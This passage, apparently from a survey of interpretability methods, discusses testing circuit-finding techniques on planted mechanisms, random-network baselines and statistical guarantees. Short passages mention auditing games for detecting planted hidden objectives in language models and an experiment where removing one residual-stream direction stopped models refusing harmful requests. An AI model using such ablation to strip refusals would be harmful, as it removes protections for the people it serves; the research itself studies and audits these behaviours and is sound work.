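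Bazzani and Mossing got a similar result in a simpler test. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 questions with a black square beside each correct option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. When the model chose wrongly, they removed the square to find out whether it had caused the mistake. A judge tried to determine the same thing from the description alone. The judge's accuracy stopped improving after the first fifth of the autoencoder's training, and none of the researchers' improvements to the method raised it. They suspect that the activations contain little information about what the model would have done without the square. If so, even an accurate description of a single activation could not settle the question, and researchers would have to remove the square and run the model again.

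## Tests with known answers and known error rates

Most interpretations are harder to check than the effect of the black square, because nobody knows which mechanism a trained language model uses. Researchers can instead test a method on a network whose mechanism they built. They can also measure how often the method would support a false claim.

### Compiling a program into a transformer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. An operation on each token separately becomes a feed-forward stage, and an operation that selects tokens and averages their values becomes an attention head.

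One program is the letter-counting one behind the tiny transformer that Miller and colleagues studied. For the input "xacx", the transformer computes what share of the characters so far are x in two steps:

| Step | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward stage: is this an x? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention head: average so far | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

The residual stream has 14 entries. Twelve represent the input, and each row of the table has its own entry. A researcher can therefore check an interpretation of this transformer against the program. A search method that leaves out the attention head is wrong, even if its result looks plausible.

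Compiled transformers are not much like trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and they have no superposition (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024, *InterpBench*), so a method might find the circuit just by listing the components that do anything. Lindner and colleagues made some of their transformers more realistic by training them to work with a smaller residual stream. The compressed versions dropped unnecessary features and stored less important ones in overlapping directions, but components that were entirely zero stayed zero.

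### Training a network to contain a circuit

Gupta and colleagues instead trained new transformers to follow known programs. They assigned each step of a program to a component of the transformer, then swapped activations between inputs during training. After each swap, the transformer had to give the same answer as the program did after the matching swap.

A network can pass this test even if components with no assigned step influence its answer. The team therefore swapped activations in those components too, and penalised any change in the output. The resulting collection has 86 transformers, of which 85 follow small compiled programs and one contains a simplified version of GPT-2's circuit for choosing between names.

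The team used 16 of these networks to compare five methods of finding circuits. ACDC, which uses interventions to decide which connections to keep, clearly beat a method that learns which components to keep. Earlier researchers had compared the two mostly on circuits that people had found by hand, and had seen little difference. Those circuits may have been incomplete, so a method could have scored lower for finding real parts that people had missed.

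The networks with planted circuits had unusually small gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes, and this may have put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage. Gupta and colleagues also found that setting some components outside the circuits to zero affected the output. They note that researchers widely consider this kind of ablation unreliable, but the result may also mean that the planted circuits are not quite the whole mechanism.

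The networks in the collection are tiny, and each does only one task. A method that fails on them is unlikely to work on a large language model, but one that succeeds may still fail there.

### When the usual score disagrees with the truth

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for finding circuits in four language models and in one network with a planted circuit for choosing names. For the language models, it measured how closely circuits of many sizes matched the full model's preference between two answers. Because the planted circuit was known, the paper could measure how often a method ranked a connection in that circuit above one outside it, which guessing would do about half the time.

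| Method | Distance from GPT-2's behaviour (0 is best) | Correct ranking in the planted circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Patching each connection | 0.02 | 28% |
| Best-ranking approximation to patching | 0.03 | 81% |
| Comparing outputs with inputs, without intervening | 0.42 | 71% |
| Random scores | 0.75 | 44% |

Patching each connection gave the best match to GPT-2's behaviour, but did worse than random scores at finding the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because the method is slow. The method also tests each connection separately, which may not predict the effect of removing many at once.

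The columns describe different networks, so they do not prove that the patching results for GPT-2 are wrong, and the test covers only one planted circuit. But a circuit that closely reproduces a model's behaviour may not consist of the connections the model uses. On the one network where the team could check, the method whose circuits best reproduced behaviour was poor at recovering the planted circuit.

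MIB also tests whether methods can find a particular intermediate result. To add 17 and 25, a person carries a one, because 7 + 5 is 12. Adding 30 and 47 requires no carry. If researchers copy the activation that represents the carry from the second sum into the first, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best method's predictions of this kind were correct 54% of the time on average across layers, and 65% at its best layer. The method may have failed to find the carry, or Llama may not carry digits at all. The second explanation is a serious possibility, because Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the same model arranges numbers partly on circles.

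Sparse autoencoder features were no better for these tests than the ordinary entries of the activations. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a later competition on the same benchmark and reports substantial improvements from methods that use more complex, non-linear translations of activations. Such translations can match even a random network to an algorithm, so these improvements are convincing only if the same methods do badly on random networks.

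### Planted objectives

Auditing games and secret-word tests apply the same idea to whole language models. Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders both had some success in these tests. This is better evidence than plausible labels because researchers could check the results against known answers.

Planted objectives may still be easier to find than natural ones. Developers often plant them with a narrow set of training examples, which can leave one unusual subject prominent in the model. Investigators may also have a copy of the model from before this training, so they can subtract its activations from those of the trained model and examine the difference. They might have no such copy if an objective developed gradually during ordinary training.

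Investigators in these games also know that there is something to find. Suppose 10 out of 100 models have a hidden objective, and a method flags 9 of them along with 18 of the 90 normal models. Testing only the 10 models with a hidden objective would show a 90% success rate, even though 18 of the method's 27 warnings are false. Researchers have to test normal models too in order to measure these false alarms.

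### What a method finds when there is nothing to find

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis tested so many places that some were bound to seem responsive by chance, and it did not correct for this.

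*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from this experiment and proposes a similar check for neural networks. Researchers apply the same method to the trained network and to many copies with random weights, then calculate:

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (number of random copies + 1)

If 3 out of 100 random copies score as well as the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With only 20 copies, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual limit of 0.05.

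The paper applies this test to probes. Probes on every layer of BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing, but the test could not distinguish the trained model from the random copies at any layer. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the trained model's middle layers did better than the random copies.

BERT may still contain the information despite these results, because the comparison measures only what training added. Much of the information comes from the words themselves, as with the "Paris" feature in a random transformer.

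In another experiment, researchers used a probe to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of the language model Pythia-160m. Using the embeddings alone, the probe explained about 45% of the variation. When the researchers kept the embeddings but randomised the later layers, it explained about 38% at the last layer. The probe did clearly better on the trained model's final layers, so they had learned to represent location in a way that random layers do not.

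The right baseline depends on the claim. Researchers can randomise one block of the network, shuffle the correct answers, or use a partly trained version. Training a probe on shuffled answers, for example, shows whether it is flexible enough to fit anything. Some of these checks need only one run of the network, so they are practical for large models too.

But a result can beat every baseline and still have several explanations. In an example from the same paper, a network copies its input to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Either component alone gives the right output for an input of 0 or 1, so the output could be explained by A alone or by B alone. A researcher can test these explanations by giving the network an input of 0 and setting A to 1. The network outputs 1, but it would output 0 if the output depended only on B. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the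 explanation that includes only A. In a large model, researchers may not know which interventions would distinguish the explanations.

### The price of a claim

Even with the right intervention, researchers have to decide how many times to run it. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower limit on that number.

One of their claims is that at most a certain number of attention heads carry the answer on more than 90% of prompts. To test a set of heads, they replace its outputs with those from a run on another prompt with a different answer. The set succeeds if the model then prefers the other prompt's answer. The claim is false if no set of that size succeeds on more than 90% of prompts.

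The team uses D* for the distance between the real network and the nearest network for which the claim would be false. It is the average amount of information that each trial provides for telling the two apart, if the researchers choose their experiments as well as possible. Suppose they want a procedure that is sure to confirm the claim eventually if it is true, and that wrongly confirms a false claim with a probability of at most α. On average, they need at least

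ln(1/α) / D*

trials, where ln is the natural logarithm. If D* is 0.02 and α is 0.05, this is ln(20)/0.02, or about 150 trials. If D* is zero, no number of trials is enough.

When there is only one set of heads to test, D* depends on its true success rate, p:

D* = p ln(p/0.9) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.1)

| True success rate | D* | Minimum average number of trials (α = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.051 | 58 |
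| 95.4% | 0.020 | 150 |
| 91% | 0.00057 | 5,200 |
| 90% | 0 | no number is enough |

Close to the threshold, halving the gap makes the claim about four times as expensive to confirm.

D* also depends on what researchers can observe. He and colleagues built two small networks, one with loops and one without, whose outputs were statistically identical after a certain delay. An experiment that only set the input and read the output at that delay could not tell them apart. Recording one internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials.

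### Circuits with a guarantee

The team tested its procedure on seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion weights. Before each test, they registered the claim, the sets of heads they would try and the expected number of interventions. They confirmed 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. For 89% of the confirmed claims, the number of interventions was within the range they had predicted.

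Researchers more commonly test a circuit on a fixed number of prompts and report the result. In six models with GPT-2's architecture, this method supported false claims 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000, when the claims overstated the circuit's success rate by half a percentage point. For example, a set of heads that works on 89.5% of all prompts will often work on more than 90 out of 100 by luck. The team's own procedure confirmed none of these false claims in 3,600 tests.

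Showing that a circuit is as small as possible takes many more interventions than showing that it works. Researchers need only one working pair of heads to show that two are enough, but to show that no single head is enough, they have to rule out every head in the model, which took about 1,000 interventions. Ruling out every pair took 100,000 to 300,000. The team established the exact size of the smallest circuit in six of the 16 combinations of model and task.

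Models with similar accuracy had circuits of different sizes. The team examined ten training runs of Pythia-160m that differed only in their random starting point. All ten models were 91% to 99% accurate at choosing between names. Two models needed only one head, four needed two heads, and three needed three heads. In the remaining model, the smallest circuit the team found had five heads.

The circuit could even change within a single training run. In the run the team followed most closely, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% after an early stage, while the share of prompts on which the best single head carried the answer fell from a peak of 93% to 29%. An interpretation of one version of a model may therefore not apply to the next version, even if both perform equally well.

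The guarantees depend on the chosen prompts, intervention and threshold. A circuit that needs three heads at a 90% threshold might need four at 95%. The circuit's size also doesn't show what the heads do. One head might detect the repeated name while another copies the correct one, or all of them might do the same thing. To find out, researchers would have to test each possible role with a different intervention.

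The procedure can also test claims that matter for safety. In five models, the team needed only 120 to 200 trials per model to confirm that removing one direction from the residual stream would stop the model from refusing more than 90% of harmful requests. The models refused 65% to 91% of such requests before the removal and at most 1.4% after it. This is strong evidence that their refusals depend on the direction, but the direction could represent something other than harm, such as a decision to refuse.

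### Error bars that allow early stopping

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses a narrower problem, which is that researchers often check their results during an experiment and stop when the results look good. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only if they choose the number of trials in advance, because each extra check is another opportunity to get a good result by chance.

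Asiaee uses intervals that remain valid no matter when the researcher stops. In one version, a hypothetical gambler bets against each possible value of the true score. If betting against a value grows the gambler's money twentyfold, the researcher can reject that value with an error rate of at most 5%.

For a circuit of 13 heads in GPT-2 small, this method needed 102 trials to confirm that restoring the heads recovered at least 90% of the model's normal preference for the right name, while a simpler method needed 1,875. A circuit of only three heads passed the same test after 110 trials. Precise error bars therefore do not show which circuit is the right one. Asiaee accepts this, and says the method solves the problem of estimating a score but does not identify the mechanism.

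Some errors also don't show up in the scores. Asiaee limits each score to between 0 and 1, so a circuit that favours the right name far more strongly than the full model does counts as a perfect match. Miller and colleagues found many such extreme scores when they examined individual sentences.

The choice of interventions can matter more than the error bars. Asiaee compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with a smaller version that had half of one layer's 512 neurons removed. When each remaining neuron's activation had a 10% chance of being swapped, the two networks agreed 99% of the time. When the chance was 50%, they agreed only 69% of the time. Both figures can be accurate, so a claim that the smaller network is faithful means little unless it specifies which swaps were tested.

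The work of He and colleagues covers more of the process, because it estimates the resources needed in advance and allows for a search among many possible circuits. Asiaee's method is easier to add to an existing experiment with one circuit and one score.

### What researchers should report

Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that papers rarely state the assumptions behind their causal claims. For example, a successful patch supports a claim about the route a model normally uses only if the patch did not activate a normally unused route. They examined ten well-known papers and found that none had a section dedicated to such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a measure such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without explaining why it would single out the cause.

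The ten papers were chosen deliberately, so these figures do not show how common the problem is. A further check of 30 papers also found no dedicated sections, but the checkers read only abstracts and basic details, where such a section would be unlikely to appear. They also often disagreed about what counted as partial disclosure.

Some of the judgments are harsh. For example, Lin and Liu recorded no falsifiability test for Wang and colleagues' study of GPT-2, although that team tested whether its circuit was complete, published the cases where it was not, and used the circuit to predict a mistake the model would make. A fairer criticism is that the team did not list which assumptions each test addressed.

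Lin and Liu ask authors to say whether a claim is causal, explain what would identify the cause, and list their assumptions. Authors should also test each main assumption or state what would count against it, and explain how their conclusions would change if it were false. This would help others design the next experiment, though it would not strengthen a weak one.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that researchers should report the uncertainty of their results and, if several explanations fit equally well, report all of them.

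*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) argues that checking should continue after publication. It proposes a shared website for failed replications, small corrections and partial results, which now often get lost in chat servers and social media. The website would also record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on, so that when an experiment or assumption fails, readers could see which other claims are in doubt.

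Lan and colleagues' main example is the dispute over networks that combine reorderings. Better records might have made the conflict obvious sooner, but resolving it required a new analysis of the weights. Lan and colleagues themselves warn against treating a completed checklist as proof that a study is correct.

### An order for the tests

Hu and colleagues propose that researchers first choose the parts of a network that might explain a behaviour. Researchers would then ask, in order, whether the network uses the information in those parts, what each part does, how the parts depend on one another, and what stays the same in other networks or under other conditions.

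An example from neuroscience shows why testing parts separately is not enough. When mice prepare to move, both halves of a brain region are active. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity soon recovered, but it did not recover when they silenced both. Each half could apparently help restore the other. Researchers would have missed this if they had silenced only one half at a time.

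Before running the tests in this section, researchers need to state the behaviour, the inputs, the interventions and a result that would count against their claim. It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least work, since a failure there can make the later ones unnecessary.

| Test | What passing it would justify |
|---|---|
| 1. The method finds planted mechanisms and raises few false alarms where there are none | Using the method on similar networks |
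| 2. The result is better than on suitable random networks | Saying that training produced what the method found |
| 3. The interpretation predicts activations on new and awkward inputs | Using it as a description for inputs of those kinds |
| 4. Changing the component has the predicted effect, and random changes of the same size do not | Saying that the component can affect the behaviour in that way |
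| 5. The interpretation correctly predicts cases where its rivals predict something else | Preferring it to those rivals |
| 6. The result holds with a stated error rate that allows for early stopping and for the search among candidates | Relying on the measured score for the stated inputs and interventions |
| 7. The interpretation predicts a mistake or other behaviour that nobody has yet observed | Using it cautiously for similar predictions |

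Researchers may have to return to an earlier test, for example if a failed prediction suggests that they chose the wrong components. They can also skip tests that do not matter to their claim. For a probe that only flags conversations, error rates on new inputs may be enough.

GPT-2's circuit for choosing names passes some of these tests, including the seventh. It has not passed the fifth, because other circuits that share few of its connections can also rank the names correctly. The evidence supports the claim that these heads help GPT-2 choose the right name in sentences of this kind, but not that they are the only circuit for the task.
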